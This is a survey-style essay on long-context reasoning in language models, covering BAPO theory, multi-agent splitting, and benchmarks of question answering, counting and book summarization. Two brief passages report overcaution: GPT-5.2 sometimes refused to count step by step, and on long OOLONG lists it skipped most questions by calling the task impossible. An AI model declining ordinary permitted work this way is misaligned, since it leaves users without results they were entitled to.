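If there are a million possible companies and the first half names 50, the reader needs about 780 bits to record which ones, or 16 per company. That is less than the names take up in ordinary writing, but it grows almost in proportion to the number of names, so the reader may as well send the list.

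The same proof applies when the reader doesn't yet know the question. Suppose a chunk answers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, one of which will be asked later. One bit is enough if the reader knows which one, but otherwise a summary that guarantees the right answer needs 1,000 bits.

Shorter summaries can still answer some questions correctly. If the 1,000 answers are completely unpredictable, information theory shows that the best possible 500-bit summary would give the right answer to about 89% of the questions. The best 100-bit summary would manage about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

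### What one look back can do

The same kind of limit may apply inside a single language model. To answer a question at the end of a text, a model has to bring information from the earlier parts to the point where it writes the answer. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, conjecture that language models can carry only a small amount of information this way accurately. They study a simplified mathematical version called a *bounded attention prefix oracle*, or BAPO. It cuts the text at any point into a first part, the *prefix*, and the rest, the *suffix*, and has three components:

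1. The *prefix oracle* reads only the prefix and sends on at most *a* bits. It has no information about the suffix.
2. The *attention function* has the whole suffix available and looks at the prefix one token at a time, deciding which tokens to send on. At most *b* of them get through, together with their positions.
3. The *suffix oracle* receives the bits, the tokens and the suffix, and gives the answer.

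Both oracles have unlimited computing power. For a text of *n* tokens with the cut after token *k*, the requirement is

*S*(*P*(*x*₁…*x*ₖ), *G*, *x*ₖ₊₁…*x*ₙ, *k*) = the correct answer

where *P* is the prefix oracle, *S* is the suffix oracle and *G* is the set of tokens that got through. This must hold for every cut. If the attention function picks more than *b* tokens, it must also hold whichever *b* of them get through. A problem is *BAPO-easy* if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for texts of any length, and otherwise it is *BAPO-hard*.

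| Problem | Question | What the suffix oracle needs from the prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INDEX | Which item is at a given position? | 1 token |
| EQUALITY | Are two lists identical? | 1 bit and 1 token |
| DISJOINTNESS | Do two sets have nothing in common? | 1 bit and 1 token |
| MATCH2 | Do the last number and one earlier number add up to zero? | 1 token |
| MAJORITY | Are there more ones than zeros? | About log₂ *n* bits |
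| MATCH3 | Do the last number and two earlier ones add up to zero? | Bits times tokens must grow at least in proportion to *n* |
| REACHABILITY | Can you get from one point to another along a list of one-way links? | Bits or tokens must grow at least with the cube root of the number of links |

With one-way communication alone, each of the first three problems takes *n* bits in the worst case. Adding a single token from the prefix makes them easy, because the suffix shows which token to look for. In DISJOINTNESS, if the cut falls between the two sets, the attention function can check each item in the first set against the whole second set and pass on a shared item if there is one. If no token is passed on, the sets are disjoint. The extra bit is for cuts in the middle of the second set, where the prefix may already contain both copies of a shared item.

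This is a strong argument for re-reading, since one look back can replace a list of every object in the depot's corridor. The result of the look back is small, but the attention function checks every token in the prefix to produce it, and in a team somebody would have to do that search.

MATCH3 stays hard because the attention function considers earlier numbers one at a time. Suppose the last number is −890, and the earlier ones include 508 and 382, which add up to 890. The number 508 matters only because 382 is also there, and looking at 508 alone doesn't reveal that. In MATCH2, when the last number is −144, the attention function can look for 144. The same step from two items to three arises with contradictions that involve three passages.

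In MAJORITY, every token counts equally, so no small selection settles the answer. Schnabel and colleagues prove this with another pigeonhole argument. They construct many prefixes with the same tokens at the positions the attention function selects, but different numbers of ones elsewhere. With too few bits, the prefix oracle must send the same message for two of these prefixes, and some suffix makes their correct answers opposite. Even if *b* grows almost as fast as the text, the number of bits has to grow with log *n*. The median and the most frequent value are at least as hard to compute, because in a list of zeros and ones, both are 1 exactly when the ones are in the majority.

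REACHABILITY is hard partly because you have to read each link to know where to look next, but the basic model selects all its tokens at once. Schnabel and colleagues prove that all three problems remain hard with any fixed number of rounds of looking back.

### Tests on language models

Schnabel and colleagues tested whether real models fail where the theory predicts. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family inputs of 6 to 200 items, with 100 examples for each setting, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In the main comparison, most models did consistently well on the easy problems at every length, but accuracy on the hard ones fell quickly as the inputs got longer, and at 200 items no model did better than guessing.

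The same pattern appeared with hotel reviews. The models were much better at finding the one negative review in an otherwise positive collection, which resembles INDEX, than at telling whether most reviews were positive. The models also had trouble following a variable through a chain of assignments in a program, which is a form of REACHABILITY.

The theory doesn't explain every result. The models also did poorly on DISJOINTNESS with the sets written as zeros and ones, even though it is BAPO-easy. Schnabel and colleagues attribute this to trouble matching positions in the two lists. The failures on MAJORITY are also puzzling, because counting to 200 takes only eight bits, which a large model surely has room for. The failures might come from what the models learned to do in training rather than from a physical limit on how much information they can carry. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't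 know the root cause.

### Writing out the steps

Schnabel and colleagues prove, however, that with enough written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, two bits and three tokens per step are sufficient for any problem a computer can solve. In the proof, the model writes out the entire memory of a simple computer after every step of its calculation. Only the memory around the computer's current position changes from one copy to the next, so each new symbol depends on a few earlier ones.

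The number of steps can be enormous, but the principle also works for small jobs. A model that writes a running count for MAJORITY needs only the last count and the next item at each step, like a reader keeping notes. When Schnabel and colleagues limited reasoning to about 250 words, the models improved only modestly on the hard problems. OpenAI's o3, which had no such limit, did extremely well, sometimes after more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

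Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that for MAJORITY, MATCH3 and REACHABILITY, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input if *a* and *b* stay fixed. They extend the pigeonhole argument by constructing two inputs that have different answers but give the model the same information at every step, so it writes the same reasoning for both.

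Some hard problems need less writing. In *pointer chasing*, each entry in a list identifies the next one to read. A model that writes down each entry it visits needs one token per step, however long the list is. This is encouraging for re-reading when each clue leads to the next, because the amount of writing depends on the number of clues, not the document's length.

Tomlinson and colleagues also found a flaw in the original model. If the reasoning begins by copying out the whole input, any later cut leaves a complete copy on one side, and an oracle with unlimited computing power can solve the problem from that copy. In theory, the system could solve even problems that no computer can. They fix this by limiting the power of the prefix oracle. The proofs that problems are hard don't rely on the flaw, so they hold with or without the fix.

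In experiments with up to 101 items and 500 examples per setting, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) fell to the level of guessing on all three hard problems when its reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input. Visible reasoning limited to 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap on MATCH3 and REACHABILITY, while 200 words was enough for 101 items. On MAJORITY, visible reasoning helped little, partly because the model sometimes refused to count step by step.

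### From one model to a team of readers

The BAPO model describes how information flows inside one transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, so applying it to a team of chunk readers is only an analogy. The model's suffix oracle reads everything after the cut, but a combiner reads none of the document. Its attention function can compare every earlier token with the whole suffix, while ordinary chunk readers never see each other's text. A team with one round of reports is more limited in both respects, so problems that are hard for a BAPO because too few bits get through are at least as hard for the team. Results showing that a problem is easy for a BAPO don't apply to the team unless a member can search the original text.

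Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, analyse teams directly. Each agent in their theory is a transformer with its own part of the input, and the agents can send each other messages one token long. How much they have to send depends on the task:

- To look up a single fact, the team needs a fixed number of messages, however many agents there are.
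- To track a state, such as whether the alarm is on, it needs messages in proportion to the number of agents. In return, 100 agents can finish a long input almost 100 times as fast as one.
- To follow a chain of *k* facts, such as "the boss of the friend of George", it needs messages in proportion to *k*. In the worst case, adding agents saves no time, because nobody can look for the boss until someone has found the friend.

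Splitting the input doesn't save much total computation in any of these cases. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a single agent can always do the same job with about the same total work, if the input fits in its context window.

They tested the theory with two of Meta's Llama models, comparing teams of agents with groups of models that each read the whole input and then voted. On alarm problems, neighbouring agents did best by combining their results in pairs, then combining those, and so on. This method's lead over voting grew as the input got longer. On chains of facts, the agents did better when they sent each intermediate answer to the whole team as a new question, though voting sometimes won on four-step chains, the shortest tested.

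Rizvi-Martel and colleagues warn that many practical systems send every report to a single manager, which moves the overload from the readers to the manager. They recommend combining reports in stages instead. But every agent in the lookup and chain tasks knows the question from the start, so these results provide little evidence about a team told only to look for anything wrong.

### What the worst cases leave open

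A proof that a problem is hard needs only some difficult inputs, and ordinary documents may not be among them. The proof for MAJORITY uses lists with almost equal numbers of ones and zeros, and the experiments did too. In the hotel test, one side led by only three reviews. If 70% of a million reviews were positive, a random sample of 100 would show a positive majority more than 999 times in 1,000.

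Allowing a tiny chance of error also helps with EQUALITY. A reader can send a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the text, instead of the whole document. Two different documents will almost certainly have different fingerprints, so the combiner can check whether two long documents match from a few dozen characters. But DISJOINTNESS still takes a number of bits proportional to *n*, even if the answer may occasionally be wrong.

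Real summaries can also hold more information than the proofs might suggest. The 128-token summaries in OpenAI's book project could in theory carry about 2,000 bits each, since the model chose every token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. That could record the answers to 2,000 yes-or-no questions about a 600-token passage. Readable English uses only a small part of this capacity, but most of a novel's details never matter later, so a sensible reader can still do much better than the worst case, by an amount that depends on how well they guess what will matter.

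Approximation works best for quantities that many passages contribute to, such as an average or the share of positive reviews, because losing a few passages barely changes the result. It works badly when the result depends on one sentence. If a sample of the depot report picked each sentence independently with a one-in-ten chance, it would have a one-in-ten chance of including the sentence about the cabinet and a one-in-a-hundred chance of including both sentences about the generator.

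## Question answering and counting: when splitting costs more than length

Splitting a document loses whatever the models reading the chunks leave out, but a single model given the whole text makes more mistakes as the text gets longer. Whether to split depends on which problem is worse. Questions with short answers are good for testing this because the answers are easy to mark.

### What length alone costs

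Longer texts often come with harder questions, so a lower score on a longer text doesn't prove that length is to blame. *Context Rot* (2025) keeps the question fixed and changes only the amount of filler. Chroma, a company with a commercial interest in search tools, hid one sentence in unrelated text and asked 18 models a question it answered, such as what writing advice the author had got from a college classmate. Scores fell as the filler grew, and fell faster when the answer shared less wording with the question. Adding near misses, such as advice from a college professor, lowered scores further. Real documents contain many near misses, so the test probably understates the problem.

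Chroma found that the sentence's position in the text made no notable difference. *General Decision Models* (2026), however, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made the least use of evidence near the middle. Their accuracy fell between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, far below the size of a modern context window.

Finding a planted sentence is also much easier than understanding a book. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) was an early attempt to test whether models could understand one. The model got an entire novel and one claim about it, and had to answer "true" only if every part of the claim was true. The claims came in pairs, one true and one false, so a model that called everything true would get half the claims right but never both members of a pair. Models were told to explain their answer before giving a verdict, but 68% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations had the word "true" or "false"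 in their first sentence.

When a document is split among several readers, someone who has read only one chapter may be able to refute a three-part claim, but can't confirm it if the other two parts depend on other chapters. Each reader would therefore have to report on each part of the claim separately.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline on a larger scale, with 26 models and texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' combined scores for lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24% lower than their combined scores for lengths up to 128,000, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Scores for finding passages fell sharply (GPT-5.2 went from 88 to 47), while scores for questions about code fell much less.

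These averages are rough. One of the three parts of the combined score comes from tests of fixed length, which makes the decline look smaller. But when a text was too long for a model's window, the team cut out the middle, so some of the largest drops are partly due to missing text.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues compared the two losses directly. Their three ratios, for task, aggregator and model fidelity, multiply. Taking logarithms turns them into losses that add up:

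loss of the system = −log(task fidelity) − log(aggregator fidelity) − log(model fidelity)

With ratios of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the losses are 0.51, 0.105 and 0.105, for a total of 0.72. About 70% of that total comes from splitting. When all three ratios are close to one, you can add the shortfalls, so shortfalls of 5%, 3% and 2% make a total loss of roughly 10%.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, every loss is small, so splitting the text makes little difference. In the second, the "Silo Effect", most of the loss comes from the task, so better readers don't help much. In the third, "Brain Fog", the text is so long that a single reader makes mistakes, and splitting it helps.

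The experiments tested five models on six tasks, using texts of 128,000 tokens split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Two of the tasks are artificial and involve looking up a value in a long list of pairs and finding a number by its rank in a list, such as the fifth smallest. The others are answering open questions about a text, answering multiple-choice questions, writing summaries, and identifying a character whose name is masked in a script. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the seven chunk sizes for two of the models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

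| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, whole text | Llama 70B, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a value | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Find a number by rank | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
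| Name the masked character | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

On the artificial tasks, splitting worked much better than reading the whole input at once. GPT-4o mini scored 0.55 on the number task with chunks of 4,000 tokens, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 0.33 when it read the whole list.

On the three tasks in the middle, splitting helped if the chunks were the right size. For example, when Llama answered open questions, chunks of 16,000 tokens beat reading the whole text, chunks of 8,000 tied with it, and the other five sizes did worse. Choosing the best of seven sizes after seeing the results would overstate the benefit of splitting, but Xu and colleagues show that a small trial is usually enough to choose the size. Five documents per size were enough to find the best size for open questions with all three models they tried. The trial was less reliable for summaries, where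 it led to a size that gave Llama a score of 0.24 instead of 0.28.

Some of these scores are close to chance. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25. Llama scored 0.23 with the whole text and between 0.26 and 0.33 with four of the seven chunk sizes.

Naming the masked character was the only task where no chunk size beat the whole text for either model. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, as expected if the clues are scattered through the script. GPT-4o mini's score at its best chunk size was only 0.01 below its score on the whole text.

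### Overlap and better instructions

A common remedy is to let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a passage cut off in one appears whole in the next. Xu and colleagues gave Llama's chunks an overlap of 1,000 tokens. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, the score for open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 and the score for summaries rose from 0.24 to 0.25. With chunks of 4,000, both scores fell slightly. The masked character was no easier to name at either size. This is unsurprising, because an overlap only helps when the two passages are almost next to each other. In a report of realistic length, it would not put the passages about the depot's cabinet and its air vent in the same chunk.

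Rewriting the instructions helped more. The simplest set-up gives every chunk reader the original question, as if its chunk were the whole document. In the better one, the planner writes new instructions for the readers and the combiner, then revises those instructions once based on some of their mistakes on practice examples. Xu and colleagues compared the two set-ups on two tasks, finding a number and answering multiple-choice questions, and the new instructions raised scores on both.

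They count the improvement as a reduction in aggregator loss, but by their own definitions, much of it seems to belong to task loss. In the example of the second smallest number, the planner changed what the readers send, and even a perfect combiner would have failed without that change.

The planner can also write bad instructions. In one published example, the question is how people are likely to dress for a graduation, and there are four options. The planner told each reader to concentrate on one option, without saying which. A reader following this instruction closely could leave out the evidence for the right answer.

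### Does splitting always win in the end?

Xu and colleagues prove that a split system has lower loss than a single strong model on long enough texts, under two assumptions. The single model's loss must grow faster than linearly with the length of the text, and the split system's loss per chunk must stay below a fixed limit. The split system's total loss then grows at most linearly, so the single model's loss eventually exceeds it.

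The proof is correct, but the result is weaker than it seems. If each chunk loses 1% of the remaining quality, less than a ten-thousandth of the quality is left after 1,000 chunks. The theorem guarantees only that the single reader would be even worse by then. Many tasks avoid this decay because of their structure, such as looking up a value, where only one chunk matters, but the theorem doesn't show this.

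Another problem is that the first assumption fails for any test a model can partly pass by guessing. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random still gets a quarter of the answers right, so its loss can't exceed 1.39 and can't keep growing faster than the text.

It is also unclear whether losses grow that fast before they reach the ceiling. GPT-4o's score for finding a number fell from 0.67 at 1,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000. In logarithms, its loss rose less than threefold while the text became 128 times as long. But most of GPT-4o's mistakes on short lists may have nothing to do with length. If we subtract them, the additional loss is 0.06 at 32,000 tokens, 0.22 at 64,000 and 0.71 at 128,000, so it more than triples with each doubling. This supports the assumption, at least near the end of the window. However, Huang and colleagues found that most of their newer models lost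 a roughly constant number of points with each doubling up to 128,000 tokens, which is much slower than the theorem requires.

It is hard to verify which tasks resist splitting, because observing task fidelity directly would require perfect readers and the best possible combiner. Xu and colleagues instead infer it from how the split system's results differ from the single reader's. They attribute the failure on masked characters to high task loss, but the main evidence for that loss is the failure itself, which bad instructions could also have caused.

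Looking up a value in a list shows that a task's category also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues use this task as their example of one where every loss is small. That fits GPT-4o, which got every answer right at every length. But Llama got only 15% right with the whole list and up to 100% when the list was split, so for Llama the task is an extreme case of confusion by length.

### What the readers send

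Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that the failure on masked characters was not inevitable. They split texts from InfiniteBench, the collection from which Xu and colleagues adapted that task. Qwen2-72B named 23% of the masked characters when it read the whole script and 46.5% when it read the script in pieces, so splitting doubled the score on a task that supposedly can't be split. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a later Qwen model of the same size never got above 15% with any chunk size, but the two versions of the task differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Splitting may have helped because a reader sometimes needs only one scene, for example if another character greets the masked one by name.

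The main difference is in what the readers send. In Zhou and colleagues' system, LLM×MapReduce, each reader fills in a record with four parts:

1. the facts in the chunk that bear on the question
2. the reasoning from those facts to an answer
3. the answer
4. a confidence score out of five

The system drops any chunk in which the reader finds nothing relevant. The facts in the records matter most for dependencies between chunks, because the combiner can join facts from two records even if both readers drew the wrong conclusion.

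Different readers may mean different things by a confidence of four, so each gets the same worked example. In the example text, Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" scores five points, "Jerry will become an athlete" 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" none. This helps the combiner choose between a stated fact and a guess. It would not help with the depot's generator, since both statements about where it was are in the text and would get five points each.

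Zhou and colleagues measured what each part contributes by taking it away. These are the scores of Llama 3 70B, out of 100:

| Version | Finding planted facts | English texts | Finding bugs in code | Finding a number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| No confidence calibration | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| No calibration, no structured record | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

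Calibration adds one to five points. The structured record adds more than 13 points on English texts and 34 on finding a number. It makes no real difference to finding planted facts, where the combiner needs only the answer.

Splitting the text instead of reading it whole helped some tasks much more than others. It raised Qwen2-72B's average across nine tasks from 54.7 to 66.0, but more than nine tenths of that gain came from two tasks, naming masked characters and looking up a value in a list. Scores rose by about one point on open questions and about two on multiple choice, and fell by five on finding a number.

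Zhou and colleagues also ran Chain-of-Agents, which passes running notes along a chain of readers, with the same Llama model. It averaged 16, compared with 69 for their own system. They suggest that later chunks push earlier clues out of the notes. But Chain-of-Agents found a planted passkey only 9% of the time. That is strangely low for a system that beat separate readers in its developers' tests, so part of the gap may come from how Zhou and colleagues set it up.

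### Counting what is in a long text

Most questions in these tests depend on a few passages, but counting can depend on every line. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a two-part test of counting.

Each text in OOLONG-synth is a long list of short items, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model must work out each item's type, for instance whether a message is spam, and then answer questions about the whole list, such as which type is most common or whether one type became more frequent after a certain date. Bertsch and colleagues removed the few items that two weaker models both misclassified, so that each remaining item would be easy to classify.

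OOLONG-real uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and their records supply the correct answers. The models had not simply memorized these records, since the best run answered six out of 100 questions correctly when given the episode number without the transcript.

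Scores fall with length in both halves:

| Model | Synth, 8,000 tokens | Synth, 32,000 | Synth, 128,000 | Real, 55,000 | Real, 175,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

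Part of the decline comes from how answers are scored. When the answer is a number, a model gets 0.75 points if it is off by one, 0.75² if it is off by two, and so on. A model that counts 99 items instead of 100 gets 0.75. If it makes the same 1% error on a list 16 times as long, it is off by 16 and gets about 0.01. A model could therefore have the same percentage error at every length and still score much lower on long lists. This doesn't affect questions that ask for a type, a date or a user.

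Some of the lowest scores also reflect questions that models didn't answer. On lists of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, often calling the task impossible, and got 53% of those right. GPT-5 got only 45% of its attempts right but did much better overall because it attempted 83% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45% of the questions at that length because it used up its output allowance on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of the records that Bertsch and colleagues sampled, apparently because it tried to label every item one at a time and ran out of room.

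More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5-nano did better with high reasoning effort on short lists, but the setting made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Among inputs of equal length, Gemini 3 Pro's longer chains of reasoning were more often wrong, perhaps because harder questions also take longer.

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether classifying the items was the hard part by writing the correct type next to each one. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 11 points, and the gain was not consistently larger on longer lists. So the main difficulty is finding the right items and adding them up. In OOLONG-real, GPT-5 gained 3.5 points from extra information about the rules of the game.

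OOLONG-synth is therefore close to an ideal case for splitting. Each reader can label a few items, and a short program can add up the results without mistakes. The recursive language models described earlier work in much this way, and they beat GPT-5 alone on the same kind of list. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that the task suits splitting but defend the test, arguing that ordinary users upload a large file and ask a question without first dividing up the job.

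OOLONG-real is harder to divide. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, come back to it an hour later, or decide afterwards that an event happened differently. If the discussion runs across two chunks, as it often does, two careful readers can each report one spell, and the combiner will count the same spell twice. Adding up separate counts only works when each item belongs to exactly one chunk, as the vaccine boxes in the depot report do.

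Searching the transcripts didn't work well either. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search by keyword and run code for up to five steps. It scored lower than when it read the transcripts directly, by 16 points with one transcript and 18 points with two. Xu and colleagues also found that keyword search lowered Llama's score on open questions, from 0.56 to 0.14. These results are evidence against opening only the passages that a search brings up, but not against dividing the whole text among separate readers, who also see passages that nobody would have thought to search for.

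### Models from 2026

Xu and colleagues' models date from 2024, and the performance of several later models drops much less with length. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on a long list of links between points. The model scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to find all the points that link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links over several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 on the same multi-step task at the same lengths. Anthropic says that the related Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks, partly by using its own notes.

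Independent tests suggest that newer models have nearly mastered finding a fact in a long text, but not using all of the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of its tasks require the model to track balls under cups as the cups are swapped, or to keep count of piles of coins. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models recalled facts almost perfectly, but on the cups, the coins and a simulated market they were often no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. The team told the models not to solve these tasks with code and used a medium level of reasoning, so the results don't show the best the models can do.

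A split system should do well on these tasks, since short reports are enough to keep track of a state, as in the alarm button example. Other tasks in LEAPS should become easier with more text, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of past games. Some scores did rise at moderate lengths before they fell. Splitting makes the chess task harder because each reader sees only a few games and may miss a habit that shows up once in fifty games.

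Task difficulty and text length also worsen each other's effects. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did quite well on the basic versions of the tasks, but their scores collapsed on harder ones.

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and most measure only how well a model reads the whole text. Someone would have to repeat Xu and colleagues' comparison using current models to find the length at which splitting now gives better results than reading the whole text. For looking up facts, that length is probably far beyond 128,000 tokens. For counting, it may be much shorter, since GPT-5's score on OOLONG-synth had already dropped nine points by 32,000 tokens.

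The readers in these experiments also knew the question before they started, except when they wrote summaries. If LLM×MapReduce had been asked only to look for problems in the depot report, it would probably have discarded the chunk with the cabinet as irrelevant.

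## Book summaries: which omissions and errors come from splitting

OpenAI's 2021 book summaries mixed up characters and left out important facts, but the project could not show whether splitting the books or GPT-3's weakness caused these problems. Later studies come closer to separating the two causes. The effect of splitting seems to depend partly on the kind of content, because summaries made this way preserve plot events much better than slowly developing themes.

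### Merging and updating

Most systems that summarize a book in pieces use one of two procedures. In *tree merging*, a model summarizes each chunk, then combines the summaries in a decomposition tree, as in OpenAI's project. In *incremental updating*, the model keeps one summary of the book and revises it after each chunk.

Updating a running summary gives the model background that tree merging lacks, but a book of 190,000 tokens read in chunks of 2,048 needs about 92 updates. During any update, the model can drop an earlier fact or introduce a new character without saying who they are.

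*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two procedures on 100 books from the previous year, which were too new for GPT-4 to have memorized published summaries. Four people with proofreading experience read GPT-4's summaries, marked whatever confused them, and wrote down their questions, such as who a "mysterious man" was. They marked 840 problems in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The table shows problems per 100 sentences.

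| What confused the reader | Merging | Updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained person, object or place | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event with key details missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Repetition | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Detail that doesn't matter to the plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grammar or unclear wording | 0.7 | 0.8 |

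The same readers preferred the updated summaries for their level of detail, by 83% to 11%, even though merging looks clearly better here. They preferred the merged summaries for structure, by 59% to 35%, and slightly preferred them overall, by 54% to 44%. A summary can avoid questions about the mysterious man by leaving him out, so the two results are connected. The readers had not seen the books, so they could notice an omission only if it left a visible gap.

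To test more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same eight problems. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds none. The team ran Claude 2 with two chunk sizes. With updating, its score rose from 78.6 for chunks of 2,048 tokens to 90.9 for chunks of 88,000, which require only two updates for an average book. With merging, it scored 91.1 with the small chunks and 90.3 with the large ones. So Claude 2's updated summaries were incoherent mostly because it rewrote them so many times, and smaller chunks did not make its merged summaries less coherent.

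### Errors that only a reader of the book can find

A coherent summary can still be false. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to check summaries of recent books they had already read for pleasure. Five models each summarized 26 books, and GPT-4 broke the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims for the readers to check. All five models used tree merging, but with very different chunk sizes. The average book had 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus often processed a whole book in one chunk.

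| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Claims faithful to the book | Summaries criticized for chronology | Summaries criticized for omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 33% | 52% |

Claude 3 Opus did best on every measure, but that may be because it was the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are more closely related, and their claims were equally faithful even though GPT-4-Turbo's chunks were almost 50 times as large. GPT-4-Turbo's summaries received fewer complaints about chronology and more about omissions, but each difference was only three or four summaries.

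The errors rarely show what caused them. Mixtral's summary of the novel *Divine Rivals* says that Roman Kitt's father is pressing him to join the family business. According to the person who checked it, the father is bribing people to get Roman his dream job. A model that saw only one tense conversation might make this mistake, but so might a weak model that had read the whole book. Of the 205 false claims that Kim and colleagues classified, 39% were about the state of a character or relationship and 32% were about events. Half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning.

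The team also tried to automate the checking, this time comparing the same model with different amounts of text. On seven of the books, they measured how well GPT-4-Turbo found the false claims, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. It scored 0.39 with the whole book, 0.25 with passages from a keyword search, and 0.26 with the quotations human checkers had picked as evidence. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book, which is still too low to rely on. A summary's errors can therefore be hard to confirm from selected passages, even when someone who knows the book selected them.

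### The same model with and without splitting

The cleanest comparison uses descriptions of characters instead of plot summaries. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo describe the main character of each of 47 recent novels, all short enough to fit in its context window. Llama 3 70B then scored each description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by experts. In a second test, a model used each description to answer multiple-choice questions about why the character made certain decisions.

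| How GPT-4-Turbo read the novel | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Motive questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 57% |
| In chunks, merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 52% |
| In chunks, updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 61% |

The model's description was best on all four counts when it read the whole novel. The same model wrote every description, so its general weakness can't explain the gap.

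With other models, splitting helped. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 194 recent books and scored how well the facts in its summaries matched those in experts' summaries. The score was 35.2 when the model read the text in one pass and 42.2 when it merged summaries of 8,000-token chunks. A smaller Llama model and a set of court documents showed the same pattern. However, the researchers cut off any text beyond the model's 128,000-token window. The average book was only slightly longer than that, but many summaries must have missed the ending.

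Merging improved coverage more than accuracy. On two automatic measures of agreement with the book, the 70B model scored almost the same after merging as when it read the text at once. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims about one book by hand and found 59% correct after merging and 60% when the model read the text at once. Adding important sentences from the original text to the summaries being merged raised the share to 73%. One book is too few to establish much, but the fact-matching score also improved, from 42.2 to 45.6. Replacing the summaries with original passages made that score much worse, because the passages contained too much casual dialogue and scene-setting.

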